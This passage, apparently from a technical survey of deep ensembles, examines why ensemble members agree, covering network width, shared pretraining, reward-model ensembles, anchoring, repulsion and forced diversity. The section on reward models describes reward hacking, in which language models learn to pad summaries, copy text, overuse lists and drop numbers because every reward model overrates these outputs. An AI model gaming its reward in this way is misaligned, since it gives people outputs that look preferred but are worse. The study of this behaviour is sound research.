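Kirsch then divided 24 residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups, from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. As the groups grew, mutual information on pictures of house numbers fell towards zero, and detection of those pictures slowly got worse. Part of the fall in mutual information comes from having fewer groups to compare. The expected variance between $S$ groups of $n$ networks is $(1 - 1/S)\,v/n$, which falls from $0.96v$ to $0.04v$ over this range, a factor of 23. Averaging within groups accounts for a factor of 12, and the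 smaller number of groups accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.9.

An ordinary deep ensemble doesn't have this problem, because its single networks can still be compared. The problem would arise if one large network worked like an average of many smaller ones, because averaging inside each member would then hide the disagreement. Kirsch proposes this hypothesis and calls it implicit ensembling. Each layer adds up contributions from many units, so wider layers might average out more of the variation between seeds.

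### Wide networks and small data sets

In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) trained ensembles of ten networks with two hidden layers, varying the width and the number of training images. On handwritten digits, mutual information fell as the networks got wider. They had expected it to rise, since more weights allow more ways to fit the data. On CIFAR-10, it was especially low for large networks trained on few images, where they had expected it to be highest. They saw similar behaviour with Monte Carlo dropout and offered no explanation for the pattern.

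Kirsch repeated the experiment on digits with ensembles of ten members, using pictures of clothing as out-of-distribution inputs. The table lists some of the widths as multiples of a base network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units.

| Width | Mutual information on digits | Mutual information on clothing | AUROC for detecting clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.228 | 0.824 |
| 8 | 0.018 | 0.162 | 0.842 |
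| 128 | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.848 |

As the networks widened, mutual information halved on clothing while accuracy on digits stayed near 98%. Detection of the clothing still improved slightly, because mutual information fell even more on the digits. A fixed threshold chosen for narrow networks would miss more of the clothing if applied to wide ones, although the ranking of inputs by mutual information did not get worse. Fellaji and Pennerath found that the ranking did get worse on CIFAR-10 for large networks trained on few images. Unfamiliar images had less mutual information on average than familiar ones, and detection was worse than chance.

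These experiments do not separate the effect of width from that of margin. Kirsch trained networks of every width for 100 passes through the data, and the wider ones may have reached larger margins in that time. The NLL he reports for digits falls from 0.002 at the smallest width to 0.00000007 at the largest. The smaller value can't be an average over test images, because at 98.5% accuracy the errors alone would contribute at least 0.01. If the two values describe typical images, they correspond to margins of about 6 and 16, a difference large enough to reduce mutual information by itself.

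The hole that Fellaji and Pennerath found for small data sets could also come from too little training. They used 200 passes for all CIFAR-10 subsets, so with a fixed batch size a network trained on 500 images took a hundredth as many steps as one trained on 50,000. The members of an ensemble trained on so few images might agree because each still gives similar probabilities to every class. The average entropy of the members' predictions would help to identify the cause, since it would be high if they had trained too little and low if large margins made them agree. Fellaji and Pennerath call for analysing epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty together.

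To look for hidden disagreement, Kirsch extracted ten smaller networks from one wide digit classifier. Each kept a subset of the classifier's weights, chosen by an optimiser to keep training loss low and make the subsets differ. The extracted networks had almost as much mutual information as an ensemble of ten separately trained wide networks, but their averaged prediction was worse at detecting clothing than the original network's prediction.

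The extraction shows that one wide network contains parts that make different predictions, but not that the network's own prediction is an average of them, because the optimiser selected parts that differed. Kirsch also split the predictions of pretrained image classifiers by region of the image, with mixed results, and there the predictions may differ between regions because the regions show different things. Kirsch accepts that the experiments are consistent with implicit ensembling but do not prove it.

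The formula $v/n$ also requires the units to be independent, but the units of one network train together on a common loss. The theory of feature learning offers another explanation, since it already predicts that wider members agree more.

### Models that share their pretraining

Practitioners often start with a network pretrained on a large, general data set and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller task. The members of an ensemble of fine-tuned models usually start from the same pretrained network, so they also share any errors they inherit from it.

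Suppose a member's error at some input is the sum of a part from pretraining, with variance $a$, and an independent part from fine-tuning, with variance $b$. If $n$ members share their pretraining, then

$$\text{error variance of the average} = a + \frac{b}{n}, \qquad \text{expected variance between members} = b\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right).$$

With $a = 0.9$, $b = 0.1$ and five members, the ensemble average has an error variance of 0.92, but the members' disagreement is only 0.08. Adding members moves the disagreement closer to 0.1, but it never includes the shared 0.9.

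In *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, Saxena, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested which random choices in fine-tuning make members differ. They varied the starting weights of the head (a new output layer added for the task), the order of the data, or the 10% of the data that each member saw. They either trained only the head or made small changes to all the weights.

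Their measure relies on a regularity called agreement-on-the-line. When many models' accuracies on familiar and shifted data fall on a straight line after a standard transformation, the rates at which pairs of models agree on the same data often fall on that line too. Measuring agreement needs no labels, so one can use it to estimate accuracy on shifted data. The method fails if the members agree too much under shift. For example, if each member's accuracy falls from 90% to 70% but two members still agree on 90% of shifted inputs, both must be wrong on at least 25% of those inputs. At least five-sixths of each member's mistakes are then on inputs the other also gets wrong.

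The table gives the average error, in percent, of the resulting estimates. The first column is for an image model with only its head trained, and the others are for small language models with all weights fine-tuned.

| What differed between members | Distorted CIFAR-10 | Questions on Amazon reviews | Questions on Reddit posts | Sentence pairs (SNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights of the head | 14.6 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 11.7 |
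| Order of the data | 37.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 | 15.4 |
| Subset of the data | 35.9 | 16.2 | 13.9 | 15.5 |

Randomly initialized heads gave the best estimates in every comparison. With the other two sources of variation, members agreed on shifted data almost as often as on familiar data, even though their accuracy had dropped. The advantage of random heads was smaller when all the weights could change. Networks trained from scratch for many passes over the data showed the regularity whichever source varied.

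Saxena and colleagues have no theory for this result, but a head trained alone is a linear model, which keeps its starting weights in directions where the training features hardly vary. Heads with different starting weights therefore stay different in those directions, and they can disagree on a shifted input, which may have large features there. Heads with the same starting weights lack these differences, whatever the order of the data. This diversity could be fragile, because a large margin can make the members of a linear ensemble agree again.

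The experiments concern accuracy over whole data sets, so they don't establish that random heads give good uncertainty estimates for individual inputs. A new head also can't correct an error that comes from the pretrained features. Saxena and colleagues also combined language models with different pretraining, including GPT, OPT and Llama models, and gave them random heads. The resulting accuracy estimates for four question-answering shifts had errors between 1.6% and 6.3%.

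### Reward models that share their errors

A reward model is a network trained to score a language model's outputs by how much people would prefer them. Developers then train the language model to earn high scores, which can lead it to produce outputs that the reward model overrates, a problem called reward hacking. An ensemble of reward models should help if different members overrate different outputs.

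Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, separated the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. They pretrained five language models from different seeds at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion weights. They then fine-tuned each model five times as a reward model for each of three tasks: helpful dialogue, summaries of Reddit posts, and factually consistent news summaries. This gave 25 reward models per size for each task.

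The 25 models had almost the same accuracy on familiar data, with standard deviations of about one percentage point or less. They differed more when they were used to pick the best of several outputs. On dialogue and Reddit summaries, two models with different pretraining seeds picked different outputs from 16 candidates more than half the time. When one model picked an output, models with the same pretraining seed scored it too highly, compared with models from other seeds.

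Ensembles of five reward models with different pretraining seeds also worked better. For Reddit summaries at the largest model size, a larger reward model scored the outputs these ensembles selected above the baseline's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that shared a pretraining seed and 85.3% for single reward models. The larger model was trained on the same preferences, so it might share some of their errors, but another language model not trained on those preferences also rated the ensembles' outputs higher.

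Even different pretraining seeds did not prevent reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues found five habits that language models developed under training because all the reward models approved of them:

- In dialogue, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, against about 8% in the human preference data.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length and also copied text from the post in passages about twice as long.
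- News summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers.

Penalizing disagreement does not solve this problem. Suppose three reward models score a padded summary at 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and a good summary at 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. The padded summary leads by 0.5 on average. Subtracting the standard deviation from each average increases its lead to 0.83, because the models' scores agree more closely on the worse summary. Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences between ways of combining the scores, and the plain average usually did about as well as any.

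They suggest that training moves the language model's outputs far from the boundary between good and bad, into a region where all reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The two-input classifier with logit $m x_1 + w_2x_2$ shows how this can happen without overtraining. At margin $m = 2$, 25% of its members vote − at the input (1, 3). Moving the input along the familiar feature $x_1$ to (5, 3) changes the logit to $10 + 3w_2$, just as increasing that feature's weight $m$ to 10 would at (1, 3), and only 0.04% of members then vote −.

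As the language model's training went on, the reward models' rankings of its outputs became less similar on average, especially between reward models with different pretraining seeds. Overall disagreement in an ensemble can therefore rise without revealing the particular errors that its members share.

Reward models can also appear to disagree when their preferences are identical. Training on preferences uses only the difference between the scores of two outputs, so adding a constant to all scores for one prompt changes neither the fit nor the ranking. If members learned different constants, their scores would differ. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this with a small penalty that keeps the scores in each pair centred near zero.

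*UMM-RM* (2025) describes several later ensembles designed to use fewer computing resources, including one that puts multiple heads on a shared network and another that uses LoRA, which fine-tunes a network by training small added matrices. A comparison it cites found LoRA ensembles more effective against reward hacking than ensembles of heads. But when members share a pretrained network, their disagreement can't reveal the errors they all inherit from it, however they are fine-tuned.

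### Telling the causes apart

To identify the cause of agreement, one has to change it while holding the others fixed.

| Suspected cause | Comparison | Expected result if the cause is at work |
|---|---|---|
| Large margins | The same members earlier and later in training | Agreement on unfamiliar inputs grows with the margin, beyond what higher accuracy explains |
| Smoothing on a graph | Networks with and without message passing | Members without it disagree more away from the labelled nodes |
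| Width | Narrow and wide networks stopped at the same margin | The wide networks agree more |
| Shared pretraining | New pretraining seeds and new fine-tuning seeds | New pretraining seeds add more disagreement |
| Inputs far along a shared feature | The same trained members on increasingly extreme inputs | Agreement grows without further training |

The comparison of pretraining seeds by Eisenstein and colleagues is the clearest test of this kind on large models. The path-graph experiment tests smoothing in the same way, but only on a toy problem. Neither Kirsch nor Fellaji and Pennerath compared different widths at equal margins.

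Averaging the members' weights can help show why their predictions agree. It generally harmed the independently trained graph networks, whereas *UMM-RM* cites work in which it made reward models more reliable on unfamiliar data. Fine-tuned models often stay close to their common starting point, so their average can still be a working network. If averaging works well, the members probably have similar weights as well as similar predictions, likely because they shared a starting point. If it fails while the predictions still agree, the cause must be something that leads different weights to the same function, such as smoothing, width or a large margin.

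## Experiments with methods that keep members apart

Researchers have proposed many ways to make the members of a deep ensemble differ more. Each method changes one part of training, so its results are also evidence about why members agree. A method can improve the averaged prediction or make disagreement a better sign of which inputs have outputs that the training data don't determine. Several methods improve one but worsen the other.

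### Weight decay and anchoring

Weight decay is the obvious way to stop margins from growing. In the two-input example, where the training data contain no information about the second input, suppose the loss also includes a penalty of $\lambda/2$ times the squared length of the weight vector. Training then stops at the margin $m$ where the push from the cross-entropy equals the pull of the penalty:

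$$\frac{1}{1+e^m} = \lambda m.$$

Ordinary weight decay with $\lambda = 0.01$ limits this margin to 3.36. But it also multiplies $w_2$ by 0.99 at every step, so after 300 steps each member's $w_2$ is 5% of its starting value, and eventually all members compute the same function. At (1, 3) they all give + a probability of 0.97. At (0, 3), where about half the members used to predict each class, they now all give 0.5, and the usual formula counts that uncertainty as noise in the data.

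*Bayesian Inference with Anchored Ensembles of Neural Networks* (2018) describes the same dilemma for regression: networks without decay overfit, and networks with decay lose their diversity. Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, develop the remedy, called anchoring, which pulls each member towards a different point. Member $k$ minimises

$$\text{average cross-entropy} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta_k - a_k\|^2,$$

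where $\theta_k$ holds its weights and the anchor $a_k$ is a random draw from the prior that stays fixed during training. Setting every anchor to zero gives ordinary weight decay. In the two-input example, let the anchor for $w_1$ be 0 in every member and let the anchors for $w_2$ come from N(0, 1). The margin stops where it did before, but each member's $w_2$ now settles at its own anchor.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Final margin | Share voting − at (1, 3), decay to zero | Share voting − at (1, 3), anchoring | Chance that five anchored members all vote + |
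|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.63 | 0% | 29% | 18% |
| 0.01 | 3.36 | 0% | 13% | 49% |
| 0.0001 | 7.23 | 0% | 0.8% | 96% |

Once training has converged, these shares depend on the penalty but not on further training. In the Bayesian version with a prior variance of 1, $\lambda$ is one divided by the number of examples, so the middle row corresponds to 100 examples. More copies of the same two examples would still bring the members together at (1, 3), because they support a larger $w_1$ under this prior.

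Pearce and colleagues compare anchoring with exact Bayesian inference when the prior and the likelihood are both Gaussian in the weights. Anchoring generally gets the mean right but underestimates the variance. For example, if a single weight has prior variance 1 and is observed once with noise variance 1, its posterior variance is 0.5. An anchored member settles halfway between the observation and its anchor, so the variance between members is only 0.25. Anchoring is exact for weights that do not affect the training predictions but do affect predictions elsewhere, such as $w_2$. Pearce and colleagues argue that real networks contain many such weights, for example the outgoing weights of hidden units that are inactive on all the training data.

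They then compared three ensembles of five networks trained on pictures of clothing. The table gives the percentage of predictions made with at least 90% confidence.

| Inputs | No decay | Decay to zero | Anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 73.3 | 63.4 | 63.1 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 30.1 | 11.5 | 6.5 |
| Handwritten digits | 10.4 | 7.2 | 4.1 |
| Distorted images | 36.4 | 34.2 | 24.6 |
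| Noise | 4.5 | 14.3 | 0.6 |

The ensembles trained with the two kinds of decay were equally confident on the training data, so a difference in overall scale probably doesn't explain why the anchored ensemble was so much less confident on noise. Disagreement among its members is a more likely reason, though the table reports only the confidence of the averaged prediction. Both kinds of decay lowered accuracy slightly, from 89.0% without decay to 87.8% with decay to zero and 88.0% with anchoring.

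In regression, anchored ensembles did best where the data contained little noise. On a yacht data set, their NLL was 0.37, compared with a published 1.18 for ordinary deep ensembles. On the three noisiest data sets, their results ranged from slightly to clearly worse. For predicting the release years of songs, for example, their NLL was 3.60, compared with 3.35. On these noisy data sets, ordinary ensembles had the advantage of learning how the noise varies from input to input.

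The strength of the penalty is hard to choose in practice. Pearce and colleagues take it from the prior, but *Neural Ensemble Search for Uncertainty Estimation and Dataset Shift* (2020) reports that anchored ensembles performed poorly on image data until a search found better values, 0.4 times the prescribed strength for CIFAR and 0.1 times for Tiny ImageNet. After such tuning, the spread between members is harder to interpret as the uncertainty that a stated prior implies.

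### Adding a fixed random function

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) keeps members' predictions different by giving each member a second network with random weights that never change. The member's prediction is the sum of its trainable network and this fixed one, called a prior function, and training adjusts the trainable network until the sum fits the data. Where there are no data, the fixed network still contributes something different to each member's prediction. Bobby He and colleagues later used a similar method for ensembles of infinitely wide networks.

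Osband and colleagues prove that prior functions, like anchoring, give exact posterior samples in linear regression if each member also trains on targets with its own added noise. In the one-weight example, this noise adds the missing variance. Each member now averages a noisy observation and an anchor, each with variance 1, so the variance across members is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5, the correct value.

A prior function doesn't limit the margin by itself. In the two-input example, let a member's logit be $(w + v)\cdot x$, with $v$ fixed and $w$ trainable. With ordinary weight decay on $w$, the sum $w + v$ converges to the same value as anchoring at $v$. Without decay, the margin grows forever and the random contribution $3v_2$ at (1, 3) becomes negligible, just as the random starting weight did. Osband and colleagues did not face this problem because their networks learned numerical values with squared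 error, whose gradient falls to zero once the networks fit those values.

They tested the method in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. In one task the agent descended a grid of $N$ rows, choosing between two actions in each. Only one of the $2^N$ possible sequences earned the reward, and each step towards it carried a small penalty. An ensemble of 20 networks estimated the value of each action, and one member, picked at random for each attempt, determined the agent's actions throughout. Disagreement is useful here because some member may overestimate the value of an untried route, which leads the agent to try it when that member is in use. If early failures had trained every member to predict no reward anywhere, the agent would not explore.

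Only the ensembles with prior functions scaled to large grids, and their learning time grew roughly as $N^3$. Decay towards the initial weights gave little or no benefit. In a second task, which required swinging a pole upright and balancing it, no method without prior functions earned a positive reward. Osband and colleagues suggest that a penalty on the weights of a large network may be a poor way to control its outputs.

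The comparison is strong evidence that keeping weights apart and keeping functions apart can have very different effects, even though the two are equivalent in the linear theory. It does not show whether anchoring works in general, because Osband and colleagues anchored each network at its own initial weights, and Pearce and colleagues got better results when they drew the anchors separately from the starting weights.

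### Limiting confidence directly

In the two-input example, limiting the margin is enough to preserve disagreement, because the cross-entropy never changes $w_2$. Label smoothing limits the margin by lowering the target probability of the correct class from 1 to, for example, 0.95. The loss is then lowest at a margin of $\ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$, and 16% of members continue to vote − at (1, 3) however long training lasts. A loss floor, which halts training whenever the training loss falls below a chosen value, has almost the same effect. With a floor of 0.05, the margin stops at 2.97. Neither method needs an anchor here. In a deep network, however, training may also change the weights that $w_2$ stands for, so limiting the margin would not necessarily preserve disagreement.

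The evidence on real ensembles is indirect. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* reports that ensembles trained with label smoothing were harmed less by a training objective that forced their members to differ. This is consistent with the idea that extreme confidence makes an ensemble behave worse, but it does not show that smoothing preserves disagreement on unfamiliar inputs. To test that, one could train ensembles from the same seeds with and without smoothing, then compare how often the members of each ensemble vote differently on unfamiliar images at equal accuracy.

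### Repulsion between weights and between functions

The methods so far act on each member separately. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, train the members together and add a force that pushes them apart. At each step, member $i$ changes its weights by

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \epsilon\left[\nabla_{w_i}\log p(w_i \mid \mathcal D) - \frac{\sum_j \nabla_{w_i} k(w_i,w_j)}{\sum_j k(w_i,w_j)}\right], \qquad k(w_i,w_j) = e^{-\|w_i-w_j\|^2/h}.$$

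The first term in the bracket is ordinary training with weight decay, since $p(w_i \mid \mathcal D)$ is the posterior probability of the weights given the data $\mathcal D$. The second term is the repulsion. The kernel $k$ is close to 1 for members near each other and close to 0 for distant ones, and $h$ sets how far the repulsion reaches. Without this term, all members would move towards peaks of the posterior. D'Angelo and Fortuin show that adding it makes the members' distribution converge to the whole posterior as the number of members grows without limit.

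The approximation is much rougher with few members. In the two-input example, suppose two members have the same $w_1$, the prior variance is 1 and $h = 1$. Weight decay pulls the two values of $w_2$ towards zero while repulsion pushes them apart, and the forces balance at $w_2 = \pm 0.52$. The members no longer collapse, but the variance between them is 0.27, whereas the posterior variance of $w_2$ is 1.

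Repulsion between weights works in this example because different weights always give different functions. In a deep network, different weights can give the same function. For example, the networks with weights (2, −1, 3, 1) and (−1, 2, 1, 3) compute the same function because they differ only in the order of their hidden units, but they are 5.1 apart in weight space. With $h = 1$ the kernel between them is about $10^{-11}$, so the repulsion is practically zero.

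D'Angelo and Fortuin therefore also apply the kernel to the members' outputs. Comparing two functions on every possible input is impossible, so the algorithm compares their predictions on a batch of training inputs. It then uses the derivative of the outputs with respect to the weights to convert the repulsion into a weight update. When fitting a curve to two clusters of training points, ordinary ensembles and ensembles with repulsion between weights were too certain in the gap between the clusters. Ensembles with repulsion between functions came close to a reference posterior from a slow but accurate sampling method.

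The results on photographs were less clear. The table shows results for ensembles trained on CIFAR-10, using the simplest of D'Angelo and Fortuin's three approximations of the repulsive force, and tested on images of house numbers as foreign inputs. The last column is the ratio of average disagreement on the foreign images to average disagreement on familiar ones.

| Ensemble | Accuracy | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, disagreement | Disagreement ratio |
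|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6% | 0.843 | 0.736 | 1.67 |
| Repulsion between weights | 85.9% | 0.838 | 0.735 | 1.66 |
| Repulsion between functions | 84.9% | 0.791 | 0.758 | 1.75 |

Repulsion between weights changed almost nothing, as one would expect if independent seeds already give distant weights. Repulsion between functions made disagreement a better detector but lowered accuracy and made entropy a worse detector. In the table, the entropy of the ordinary ensemble is still the best detector of the house numbers, so repulsion would have helped only someone who specifically needed the disagreement, and the gain would have been small.

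Repulsion between functions did not have this drawback when the members were trained on pictures of clothing and tested with digits as foreign inputs. Detection scores rose from 0.958 to 0.971 using entropy and from 0.975 to 0.980 using disagreement, and accuracy was slightly higher. D'Angelo and Fortuin state that all their methods improve on ordinary ensembles in accuracy and diversity, but their CIFAR-10 figures contradict this.

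### Choosing where members should disagree

Steger, Knoll and colleagues (2024), in *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles*, attribute such losses to applying the repulsion on training images. Members should agree on these images, so pushing their predictions apart there can make the networks underfit. It may also leave their predictions unchanged on out-of-distribution images, which can have features that never occur in the training set.

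They apply the repulsion to unlabelled images from another source instead, such as Tiny ImageNet images for a network trained on CIFAR. If none are available, they cut the training images into patches and shuffle them, which destroys the shapes that the labels refer to. In the two-input example, this corresponds to including (1, 3) as an unlabelled input. At a training margin of 10, a member predicts − there only if its $w_2$ is below −3.3, which almost never happens by chance. Repulsion at (1, 3) can push one member's $w_2$ that low without raising the training loss.

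Steger and colleagues also reduce the computation by giving one shared network several output heads and applying the repulsion only between them. The repulsion makes the heads differ, so they don't need different starting points and can be added to a pretrained network. They report competitive results in detecting inputs unlike the training data, in calibration when the data shift, and in choosing new training data, all with little extra computation.

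The shared network limits what the heads can disagree about. In the two-input example, if it passed on only the first input, no head could respond to the second. Steger and colleagues therefore require a pretrained network to preserve differences between inputs if only the heads are to be retrained. Heads that have learned to disagree on Tiny ImageNet pictures will probably disagree on similar pictures. This shows that training worked on the chosen inputs, but it is weaker evidence that the heads will disagree on a kind of image that nobody thought to include.

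Another approach needs no additional data. Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, penalise members for responding to the same changes in the input. For each pair of members $f$ and $g$, they add to the loss a multiple of

$$\mathbb E\big[\cos^2\big(\nabla_x f(x), \nabla_x g(x)\big)\big],$$

averaged over the training inputs. The gradient $\nabla_x f(x)$ gives the direction in which a small change of the input raises the output of $f$ fastest. If the two gradients are at right angles, the change that raises $f$ fastest leaves $g$ the same. The members can then agree at every training point and still extrapolate differently.

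The gradient of a linear classifier is its weight vector, so in the two-input example the penalty is zero for the weights (10, 10) and (10, −10), which are at right angles. Both members have margin 10, but at (1, 3) their logits are 40 and −20. The penalty depends only on the angle between the gradients, so a growing margin does not weaken it. But the method assumes that the second input might matter as much as the first, which the data neither support nor contradict. It also limits the number of members, because no third weight vector in two dimensions can be at right angles to both.

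Ross and colleagues first trained pairs of small networks on two-dimensional data with large gaps. Networks that differed only in their seeds learned essentially identical decision boundaries, while those trained with the penalty learned clearly different ones at nearly the same accuracy. They also tried negative correlation learning, an older method that rewards different predictions on the training data. Weak settings had no effect, and strong ones reduced one member to random guessing. At carefully chosen settings in between, the boundaries moved within the region of the data but stayed alike outside it.

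The next experiment used five tabular data sets. In each, the models trained on the half of the points closest to the centre and were tested on the outer half. The score is the AUROC for telling the two classes apart.

| Data set | Score, different seeds | Score, gradient penalty | Error correlation, different seeds | Error correlation, gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
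| Ionosphere | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Sonar | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| SPECTF | 0.83 | 0.84 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Electricity | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Members trained from different seeds made almost the same errors far from the training data, which is unusually direct evidence that changing only the seed can fail to produce useful diversity. Ross and colleagues trained these networks with weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero and may have contributed to the similar errors, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of margins. The penalty made the errors much less correlated on every data set but substantially improved the score on only two. It helped only modestly when the training and test points came from the same distribution.

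Ross and colleagues used networks with one hidden layer of 256 units, far smaller than typical image classifiers. The method requires second derivatives, which add computation, and it behaved inconsistently in networks whose hidden units saturate. It also assumes that a small change to an input in any direction produces another plausible input. This is a poor assumption for images, so they propose a modified version for them.

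### When forcing diversity makes the ensemble worse

Abe and colleagues' study *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* is the largest test of whether rewarding members for making different predictions improves an ensemble. They trained 574 ensembles, using six architectures, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet. For each ensemble, they rewarded or penalised disagreement between members on the training data to a varying degree, using one of four measures of disagreement.

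| Members | Change in training | Ensembles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small networks | Reward for disagreement | 86 | 73% improved |
| Small networks | Penalty on disagreement | 82 | 56% got worse |
| Large networks | Reward for disagreement | 134 | 61% got worse, 29% showed no significant change |
| Large networks | Penalty on disagreement | 149 | 74% stayed similar or improved |

On ImageNet, an ensemble of three ResNet-18s had an accuracy of 71.5% with ordinary training, 71.4% with a mild penalty on disagreement, and 70.2% with the strongest reward for disagreement. The pattern was similar for NLL, for calibration and for accuracy on CIFAR-10.1.

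This happens because large networks are usually right and confident, and changing a confident correct prediction can only lower the probability of the true class. If two members both give the true class a probability of 0.99, the ensemble's NLL is 0.010. If one member drops to 0.80 so that they differ, the average falls to 0.895 and the NLL rises to 0.111. The reward for disagreement cannot act only on mistakes, because that would require knowing in advance which test predictions are wrong. Abe and colleagues looked at the test images on which the reward had increased disagreement most, and found that an ordinary ensemble would have classified most of them correctly.

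If this account is right, regression should be different, because members that would both predict 10 can instead predict 9 and 11 without changing their average. Large regression ensembles did sometimes benefit from the reward. The account is also consistent with the smaller harm under label smoothing, because smoothing keeps predictions away from the extremes.

Diversity helped little even when it did not make the individual members worse. Abe and colleagues also built more than 1,000 ensembles from networks with different architectures but similar performance. At a given level of member performance, these mixed ensembles did slightly better than ensembles of one architecture. Choosing better members helped far more, even though better members disagreed less.

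All these measures evaluate the averaged prediction. They give good reason not to force disagreement to make a large classifier more accurate, but they don't show whether the disagreement itself became more or less informative. In D'Angelo and Fortuin's CIFAR-10 experiment, it became slightly more informative while the average got worse. The four rewards also act on training inputs, where the labels are known, so the result is weaker evidence against methods that create disagreement elsewhere, as Steger and colleagues do. D-BAT (Pagliardini and colleagues, 2022) also trains members to disagree on unlabelled inputs, and Abe and colleagues place it among the methods whose reported gains come from small networks.

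Training can also push an ensemble towards diversity unintentionally. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary independent training with joint training, which directly minimises the loss of the averaged prediction. Although the ensembles were tested on that same averaged prediction, joint training did worse for all eight architectures tried on ImageNet. Five ResNet-18s reached 68.1% accuracy when trained independently and 62.7% when trained jointly. The figures for three DenseNets were 70.6% and 60.8%. Under the joint stopping rule that Fredsgaard and Schmidt tested, by contrast, members train independently and the averaged prediction is used only to decide when they stop.

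Joint training does worse because it minimises the ensemble's loss, which equals the members' average loss minus their diversity. This rewards diversity of any kind, including errors that cancel out. Suppose the target is 10 and the loss is squared error. If both members predict 10, the average loss and the diversity are both zero, so the ensemble's loss is zero. If they predict 5 and 15, the average loss and the diversity are both 25, so the ensemble's loss is still zero. Jeffares and colleagues call this learner collusion. The errors cancel on the training data but not reliably on new data, so the ensemble generalises worse.

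Collusion also makes disagreement useless as a measure of ignorance. The members in this example are 10 apart at an input whose answer the data determine exactly, and an error bar based on their spread would be widest where it should be zero. Large disagreement on unfamiliar inputs is therefore not enough to show that a method works. Disagreement must also stay low on familiar inputs, which the ratio in D'Angelo and Fortuin's table measures, and be higher on inputs the ensemble gets wrong.
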